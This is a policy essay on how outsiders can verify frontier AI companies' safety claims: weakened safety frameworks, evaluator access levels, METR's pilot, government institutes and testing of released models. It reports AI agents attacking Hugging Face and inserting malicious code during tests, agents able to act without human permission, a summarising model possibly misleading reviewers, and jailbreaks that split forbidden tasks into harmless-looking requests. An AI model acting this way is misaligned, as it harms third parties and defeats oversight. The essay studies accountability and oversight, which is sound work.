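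Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it was changed because it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). If Anthropic had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it might have had to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

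Karnofsky's account matters because outsiders depend on the same judgments. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that a firm tests less if a bad result will hurt it more. Karnofsky describes pressure after testing, when the company must decide what its results mean. Anthropic defines its thresholds in words and relies heavily on expert opinion to apply them, so this pressure could easily affect its conclusions. Dropping the pause reduces the harm an honest finding does to the company, but it also reduces what the finding obliges the company to do.

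The new policy added periodic risk reports and outside review, which have given the public much more to read. In the August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic admitted that its biological-weapons filters had not covered contractors. If the pressure has eased, Anthropic should also be more willing to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. The evidence for this is mixed so far. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, but it placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 weapons threshold even though it found the model hard to judge.

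Anthropic at least explained the change at length. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Google and xAI had weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without a clear justification. One of Google's thresholds had mentioned a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, but the new version referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The revised framework also allowed Google to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and often replaced "would" with "may". Such edits could reflect lessons learned, and internal practice may not have changed, but without an explanation outsiders can't tell whether a company is improving its framework or backing away from its commitments.

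Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated their promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still came first in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with a C+. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

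### What watchdogs notice and what they miss

The Midas Project's public tracker, Watchtower, records changes to safety policies and violations of them, so it has little to record when a company publishes a promised report on time. Routine publications such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) rarely make the news. Improvements can also get little notice. Google published its April 2026 revision of the framework without a press release, although an outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged it better overall than the previous version.

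Gallagher concludes that companies seem to set aside safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The cases are consistent with this, but a list of failures cannot show how often it happens. There are also counterexamples, such as OpenAI's decision to pause some internal work over Astra's hacking ability. A long record of routine reports is only modest reassurance, because most of them require little sacrifice from the company, and a promise is tested hardest when keeping it would delay an important product.

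Watchdogs can also miss serious failures because they can only follow up on public evidence. They caught xAI through the MASK score in its own model card, Google through a jump on a public benchmark, and OpenAI through a note in its system card. If xAI had left out that score, it would have appeared more compliant. A company that skipped a promised test on a model it used only internally might leave no public evidence.

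A fairer count would list every major release over a period and record, for each one, whether the report came out on time, whether it included the promised tests, and whether the company followed its own thresholds. Wang and colleagues came closest to this by asking the same questions of every signatory, but they examined only one flagship model per company and stopped before the 2025 cases.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish how they have met each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. Anthropic already has a web page that does something similar. Someone else would still need to check these accounts, because companies can interpret their promises in their own favor. Meta, for instance, claimed to have fulfilled its promise to share information about risks by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because they gave credit only for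 sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

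## Outside evaluators: access, independence and the right to publish

Outside evaluators could check what companies cannot credibly check themselves. To do so, they need a version of the model without safeguards, enough time to test it, and some inside information about how the company built and tested it. For the public to benefit, they also need the freedom to publish and an income that does not depend on what they find. Companies still mostly decide how much of this access and freedom to grant.

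### Access, information and time

With black-box access, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings and lets evaluators train it on their own data. White-box access gives them access to the whole model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels by combining these types of model access with the information and time evaluators are given, and each level includes everything in the one before.

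| Level | What evaluators can do | What the company tells them | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model before release, with refusal training and filters removed, and read its raw reasoning | Topics included in and left out of training, the standing instructions, how the safeguards work, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
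| AL2 | Train the model on their own data, see the probability it gives each possible next word, and see how the filters respond | A detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter the model's internal activity, and test the filters directly | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, when the release decision depends on the results |

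Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 is the least access a company can offer under the EU's code of practice, though they accept that the code is open to interpretation. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, half of what the code suggests.

In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and try some basic prompts, but they rarely have time to build tools that suit the model or to rerun a test that broke. Better tools sharply raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's hacking test, so a rushed outside evaluator can underestimate a model as badly as its developer can.

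Companies have real reasons to limit access. A model's word probabilities can reveal details of its design, and a dishonest evaluator could use the version without safeguards to plan an attack. Long evaluations take up employees' time and may delay a release. The company may also change the model so much in 20 business days that the evaluators test a different version from the one released.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. They consider AL2 clearly achievable. Evaluators also have their own safeguards. METR (2026), for example, restricts its most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. However, a non-disclosure clause that protects a trade secret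 can also stop an evaluator from publishing an embarrassing result.

Inside information matters most when a model does badly on a test. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI assured METR that its own internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such assurances are useful because a company would take a risk by lying, but the evaluator still has to trust the company it is checking.

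### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers can judge an outside test only if they know the conditions under which it took place. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it covered each of nine kinds of background information. The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (an average of 1.25) and how they had tested it (1.15). But they averaged 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes conflicts of interest and the terms of the contract.

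Only 7 of the 20 reports specified what access, computing power or time the evaluators had. Only 3 gave details about how the company chose the evaluators, what conflicts of interest they had or what they had agreed to, and these details tended to concern the people who provided human comparison scores, not the main evaluation team. No report stated what changes to the model would make its findings out of date.

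Staufer and colleagues measured how much the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were, and their three-point scale is crude. But the missing details can greatly change how a reader should interpret a reassuring result. A finding of no dangerous capability is fairly strong evidence if the evaluators had an unrestricted model for a month, but very weak evidence if they had only the public version for three days.

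The experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues gave fairly innocent reasons for the omissions, such as lack of time and a belief that the technical details were enough. Official guidance did little to correct this, since only 8 of 21 laws, standards and company policies called for reports to cover the integrity of the process, and only 2 called for them to cover access and resources.

### METR's pilot with four companies

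METR published much more about its terms in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was improving.

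METR then wrote a private report for each company and a single public report on all four. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

This was a considerable advance on testing one model shortly before release. The pilot covered models that the public could not use, which the White House commitments had left out. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the broader access allowed METR to put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. However, the assessment period ended on March 16 and the public report did not come out until May, by which time the companies may well have had stronger models.

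The companies had no right to approve the public report. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its reports for approval. This time it sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

A company could still exert influence by leaving silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. As in Dye's model, they can't distinguish a company that left over a bad finding from one that never joined. The four companies that stayed may have been those with the least to fear from the findings.

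Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. The report therefore omits some interesting supporting details without any note to the reader. The lack of notes makes this worse than the marked redactions in Anthropic's risk reports, but it is better in that an outsider had read the removed material and was prepared to state publicly that it did not affect the conclusions.

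METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful evaluator might have cut such claims anyway, but readers cannot know whether flattering claims had to meet the same standard.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. That probably made it easier for the companies to take part, but it weakened one of the main pressures on them to improve. When a report discusses four companies without ranking them, the worst one has little reason to worry about how its customers or investors will react.

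METR stands by its conclusions but concedes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Funding is unlikely to be the main threat to its independence. METR is funded mainly by donations, has accepted no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it studies. A developer can still refuse to take part in future evaluations, even though it cannot threaten METR's salaries.

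### The review of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI kept more control over an investigation later in the year. After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, the company invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

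OpenAI defined the review period as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records the reviewers read dated from July 7 or later. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), gives the period as July 7 to 13.

OpenAI said the period began on June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store that day, and ended on July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The reviewers' own analysis supported the end date, but they did not have permission to investigate the start date. The period left out earlier misbehaviour during training, which had begun in May, and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

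The two sides also agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was reasonable to ask, although a "yes" would also shift some of the blame away from the model. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's response, so while the reviewers could explain a great deal about the agents, they could say very little about whether OpenAI had been careless.

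OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the attack. METR pointed out in its drafts that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI twice invited the reviewers back, eventually supplying a much broader set of 1,196 transcripts. To see how much was still missing, the reviewers tried to trace 100 randomly chosen agent messages to transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

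Few outside evaluators have been able to measure how much of the record a company gave them. But the first, narrower selection shows what might have happened if OpenAI had kept to the original plan of two days on its premises. The reviewers got six days, though they still could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted.

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the attacking agents had been copies of the same model. METR found some of the model's summaries too charitable to the attackers and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the reviewers.

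OpenAI agreed at the start that the reviewers could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. METR included over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, citing intellectual property. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the reviewers changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 in free computing credit.

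OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Forlini (2026) compares the two in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's 37-page report covered the months before the attack and the days after it, but left out the prompt that researchers had given the agents. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had taken about a week to learn of the breach. The outside report had 91 pages but covered a much narrower subject. The independent firms did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to verify it, so for most of the period the public has only the company's version.

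### What government institutes publish

Government evaluators do not need a company's money, and they can have access to classified knowledge about weapons. But they have told the public less about individual companies than METR has.

The UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) released its first results in May 2024. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that the institute tested five leading models and identified them only by colour. Readers learned something about the state of the technology, but could not tell which company's safeguards had failed. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart published reports that named the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Staufer and colleagues gave each of these reports an average score of 1.25 for background information, compared with 0.86 for all 20 reports.

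Reports naming the model tested did not become the norm. An undated Raconteur article counts only two detailed evaluations from the institute, compared with 22 models it had tested anonymously. The institute now also publishes a regular *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the first edition, its testers found that the time they needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The UK government describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

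Such trends help people who need to prepare for what AI can do in general, such as hospital security staff, but they are of little use for holding a company to its promises. According to the UK government, the more specific findings inform the institute's regular discussions with companies, national security partners and other governments.

The institute can name companies quickly. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, the institute revealed that agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to insert malicious code into an outside software project during its tests the week before. The institute decides what to publish, but its testing remains voluntary for developers. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,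 defended this arrangement without ruling out a law.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has wider access and is more secretive. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it models that have reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

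That is better coverage of the riskiest models than almost any other outside evaluator has had. But the announcement contains no promise to publish results, and companies have revealed some of the centre's work themselves. For example, the public learned from OpenAI's system card what CAISI's testers had seen GPT-5.3-Codex do.

A government institute also needs independence from politicians. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. A centre whose director can lose the job within a week would find it hard to publish a result the government disliked, though the episode does not show that anyone has altered a test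 result.

Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that on August 3 the White House completed a new voluntary framework for testing AI models without releasing the document, the measures it would use or the date testing would begin. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which tests a company is supposed to take or whether it passed them.

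### Rival companies and results inside system cards

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and each published its findings that August. Rivals have the skill to test one another, do not need outside funding, and may be motivated to find a competitor's mistakes. But a company that expects its own models to be tested in return has a reason to soften its criticism.

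The exchange reveals little about dangerous capabilities. It mainly tested how the models behaved, such as whether they flattered users or cooperated with harmful requests. It also covered only released models, and companies would probably be much more reluctant to give a competitor access to an unreleased one.

Most results from outside evaluators, such as those of SecureBio and Irregular on Astra, reach the public through the developer's system card. The results may be accurate, but readers usually cannot tell whether the evaluators found anything else.

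Some evaluators publish their findings separately. METR released an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A month earlier, METR (2026) had published two versions of its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the section, and added an appendix explaining how the versions differed. Readers could therefore see METR's views both before and after the revisions, which a quotation in a system card would not have shown.

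### When an outside test can replace the company's own

SecureBio's score for Astra on its own virology test was almost the same as OpenAI's. If OpenAI had published nothing, readers could have learned almost as much about the model's performance on that test from SecureBio's score alone, provided that SecureBio was free to release it.

Other evidence is much harder to replace. An outside evaluator might lack the money for a long laboratory trial with people, and it cannot know what a company noticed during training unless someone tells it. It also cannot test a model that the company never offers. METR had to rely on the four companies in its pilot to identify their most capable models.

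A model's success at a task proves more than its failure, so an alarming result can be convincing after only a day's access. To inform the public, the evaluator then needs only permission to publish it. How much a reassuring result proves depends heavily on how much access the company gave, so readers should check the terms of access before relying on the score.

### Whether publishing everything would reduce access

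Evaluators have a practical argument for withholding some findings. While access is voluntary, a company that expects every embarrassing discovery to become public may stop inviting evaluators in. When METR wrote about the Hugging Face attack, it worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and it acknowledged that this worry had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions.

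To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose eight of ten companies would admit evaluators who publish half of what they find, but only four would admit evaluators who publish everything. If each evaluation produces ten findings, the public learns of 40 either way. But under full publication, nobody outside examines the other six companies, which probably include those with the most to hide. Partial publication also gives the eight companies a chance to fix problems that evaluators report privately.

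It is uncertain how many companies would refuse. Four of the largest developers joined METR's pilot without a veto over the public report, which suggests they can tolerate more openness than they had previously allowed. But they could also leave silently and remove their own information, and they might not have joined without those options.

The argument also depends on the company's right to refuse access to evaluators, much as Polinsky and Shavell's depends on a firm's freedom not to test. If a law required developers to admit evaluators, the prospect of full publication could no longer lead them to refuse access. Companies could still be slow and unhelpful, and some details would still be too dangerous to publish, but neither problem justifies withholding the general conclusion.

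Standard terms could achieve part of this without a law. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed a standard called AEF-1, which Charnock and colleagues discuss. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluators are testing. The access levels could give developers and evaluators a shared vocabulary, and Staufer and colleagues' checklist could ensure that readers learn the terms of an evaluation. The Decoder reports that METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of incidents.

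Publication terms are best settled before anyone knows the results, because a company that has already seen a bad finding will bargain harder over what the evaluator may publish. If the terms were standard and public, a company that rejected them would have to explain why. Evaluators could also announce the start of each evaluation, so that none could be dropped without the public knowing.

In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. A licence for evaluators could depend on skill, financial independence and honest reporting, and an evaluator that was too lenient with its clients could lose it. Companies would still look for the most lenient licensed firm, so a safer system would have the government assign evaluators and pay them from a fee charged to all developers.

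A licensing body would first have to define a competent evaluation, and specialists do not yet agree on how to show that a test has brought out a model's full ability. It might also license only evaluators who suit the government of the day. The removal of CAISI's director makes this a real concern, which is a good reason to let unlicensed researchers keep testing and publishing as well.

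## What the public can learn from models already released

Nobody needs a licence or an invitation to test a model that is on sale. A researcher can open an account, run experiments and publish the results without giving the developer a draft to edit or relying on an agreement the developer could end. If such testing revealed enough about the dangers of released models, a law requiring companies to publish their own tests would add little.

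### Why released models are a good source

The public can study a released model for as long as the company sells it, whereas METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5 before its launch. People also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Glazunov and Brand got their much higher hacking scores for GPT-4 Turbo when it was already on the market.

Outsiders can also compare companies without their cooperation. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) put the same chemistry questions to four models from three companies, using only the commercially available versions. METR had avoided inviting such comparisons in its pilot.

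Real use has another advantage now that models often recognise tests, because a customer with a genuine task gives the model much less reason to suspect one. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### What tests, incident records and misuse reports have found

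Independent testing can show which requests a released model will answer. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model that anyone can download. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safeguards), the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. By repeating the same biology questions, SecureBio noticed within about a week that Opus 5.5 had begun answering more of the harmless ones.

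People are free to test released models, but Reuel and colleagues found that almost every benchmark score came from only one party.

Incident databases collect reports of harms from many companies' products. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more press attention. These databases work best for harms that a victim or journalist notices, such as scams, fake videos and bad advice from chatbots.

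Developers can see much more of what their users do, and some publish part of it. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks that broke its rules (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

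Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that AI is becoming more useful to attackers. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described individuals running attacks on several victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The two companies have different users and may judge novelty differently, so comparing their reports gives only a rough idea of the trend.

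One of Anthropic's cases involved a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until it went undetected. This is better evidence of practical hacking skill than most benchmark scores, because the targets had real defences. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July, which gives outsiders some confirmation.

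Misuse reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. If a company bans more accounts this year than last, misuse may have increased or detection may have improved. A single company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began only after a lead from WhatsApp.

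These reports are also voluntary. They draw on released models, but the public learns only what the company decides to tell.

### One model sold in two forms

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names, Fable and Mythos, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models.

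Anthropic's joint system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, shows how much the public version conceals. When someone uses Fable 5.1, an automatic monitor examines the model's internal activity and flags anything related to hacking. A separate model then helps decide whether to block the exchange. As with Fable 5, blocked requests usually go to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's hacking results almost exactly matched those of Opus 4.8, so Anthropic did not report Fable 5.1's scores separately.

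Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 produced 245 working exploits in 250 attempts to attack known flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. Someone testing Fable 5.1 would have seen none of this improvement. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so the exploits were not complete attacks on a real user's computer.

The hacking work that Fable 5.1 does allow could also give the wrong impression. It will search source code for flaws but will not turn them into attacks. In another of Anthropic's tests, which covers both steps, three models differed mainly in the second, which the public cannot test. They were about equally good at finding flaws, with success rates of 78.7% for Mythos 5.1, 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5. But Mythos 5.1 hijacked the running program on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

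For ordinary coding, the public version is a much better guide. TechSpot reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic produced both figures, but anyone with an account could try to reproduce the Fable 5.1 score.

The gap in biology is harder to see from outside because Opus 5 answers the biology requests that Fable 5.2 blocks. An ordinary Fable user could not have discovered the results of Anthropic's test, in which teams of scientists had 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 to work on demanding research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, according to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the estimate does not mean that the model produced workable plans.

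Outsiders also can't infer much from changes in how often the filters block requests. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, but Anthropic considered the safeguards just as robust, according to Help Net Security. If so, most of the drop came from blocking fewer harmless requests. A user who noticed only that the model blocked less could not tell whether it had also become more dangerous.

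Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) notes that Fable 5 tells users when it passes a request to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, as readers quoted it on launch day, described a different set of limits, on help with building frontier AI models, that "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic revised its description of these limits two days later. Hidden limits are especially bad for outside testing because a researcher would mistake a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability.

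### Researchers who risk their accounts

A good test of safeguards looks like an attack, because the researcher asks for forbidden help in many different ways until something works. Companies' automatic systems try to detect this behavior, and their terms of use often prohibit it.

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy. They argue that independent researchers lack legal protection and have no proper system for reporting what they find. As a result, many do not report flaws, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. They propose a standard report form, a coordinating centre that would pass reports to every affected company, and legal wording that developers could use to protect researchers acting in good faith.

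HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced safe harbour wording for AI testing in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. But Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) points out that the protection covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. A researcher comparing five developers' models would need all five to adopt the wording for the whole study to be covered.

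Losing an account is a more ordinary risk than a lawsuit. In October 2026 a security researcher known as log4j reported that OpenAI had disabled their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had been posting about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, and denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit flaws. OpenAI had not confirmed what prompted this by October 28, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*. A researcher who depends on an account for other work might reasonably avoid the risk, though one unexplained case does not show that companies often punish researchers.

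Companies have a good reason not to exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into. Verification programmes are a way to separate researchers from criminals, but they also let the developer choose who may test the less restricted model, which removes the main advantage of testing released models.

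### Harm that leaves no public trace

Propaganda and scams have to reach people to work, so outsiders can often find them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows a photograph of a data centre beside an AI-edited version that a likely fake account had posted on X. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which OpenAI used public sources to find online activity that matched tactics a user had described to ChatGPT. Other investigators could at least look for the same posts.

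A model's help with a biological weapon would probably stay hidden until someone used or seized the weapon. Anthropic's September report describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, and Anthropic knew of no private company that had published such evidence before. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the work to two of its weakest, which Anthropic judged had provided mainly clerical help.

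In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The model wrote the whole application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

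Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and stressed that it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm. That is a good reason for discretion, but without the names readers cannot check the cases or judge whether the company assessed them correctly.

Anthropic could not see everything either. One platform that served virologists hid its content by using a service that did not retain data, and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the operator regained access within days. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An outsider with a normal account could not have run that search.

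The same report links only one case of misuse to Fable or Mythos, in which someone copied a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The safeguards on those models may work well, or the most careful users may have escaped notice. Outsiders have no independent record that would show which explanation is right.

### What 10,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose researchers send a model 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. If the model's true failure rate is p, and each request is an independent sample of how people use the model, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The researchers can't rule out lower failure rates, but they can rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion similar requests would produce about 300,000 failures.

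A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests. The table shows how slowly the reassurance grows.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this could mean in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

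The last column gives upper limits, and the true number could be zero. Most people never ask for anything dangerous, so a billion ordinary conversations contain far fewer than a billion chances to fail. But such limits also apply to real tests. According to Anthropic, the security firm 10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 over 6,700 hacking prompts and got nothing an attacker could use. If those prompts are treated as a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4.5 in 10,000.

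Mass use can reveal failures that testing misses. If a model fails once in a million requests, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of catching it, while a billion requests will produce about 1,000 failures. Whether the public hears of them depends on who receives the answers. Some people who get a false or abusive reply will complain, but someone who gets useful help with a weapon has good reason to keep quiet.

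An average failure rate also describes deliberate misuse poorly, because attackers look for a method that works and then repeat it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, made over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But in ten sessions it got useful pieces of a forbidden task by splitting the task into requests that each looked harmless, and in four of those sessions it eventually obtained a working attack with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic thinks weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own, so Fable may have added little.

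Real attackers use the same approach. In one Iranian operation, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller sessions. A low failure rate on direct requests is therefore weak evidence that safeguards will stop an attacker who has learned to avoid making them.

### Evidence that arrives after release

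People who study a released model cannot inform the decision to release it, and the company may replace the model before they finish. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that. A six-month study of Fable 5 that began at its launch would appear after both newer versions.

Misuse reports can be slower still. The one Anthropic published in September covers operations it disrupted as early as December 2025. A company may also act too late to undo the harm. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Before Anthropic banned the group's accounts, it had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

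Companies can reduce this problem by releasing a model in stages. Anthropic gave its early Mythos models to a limited group of organisations through Project Glasswing, which grew from about 50 partners to roughly 200 in June 2026, according to Help Net Security. Problems can then emerge before millions of people have access, but the public still depends on Anthropic or its partners to reveal them.

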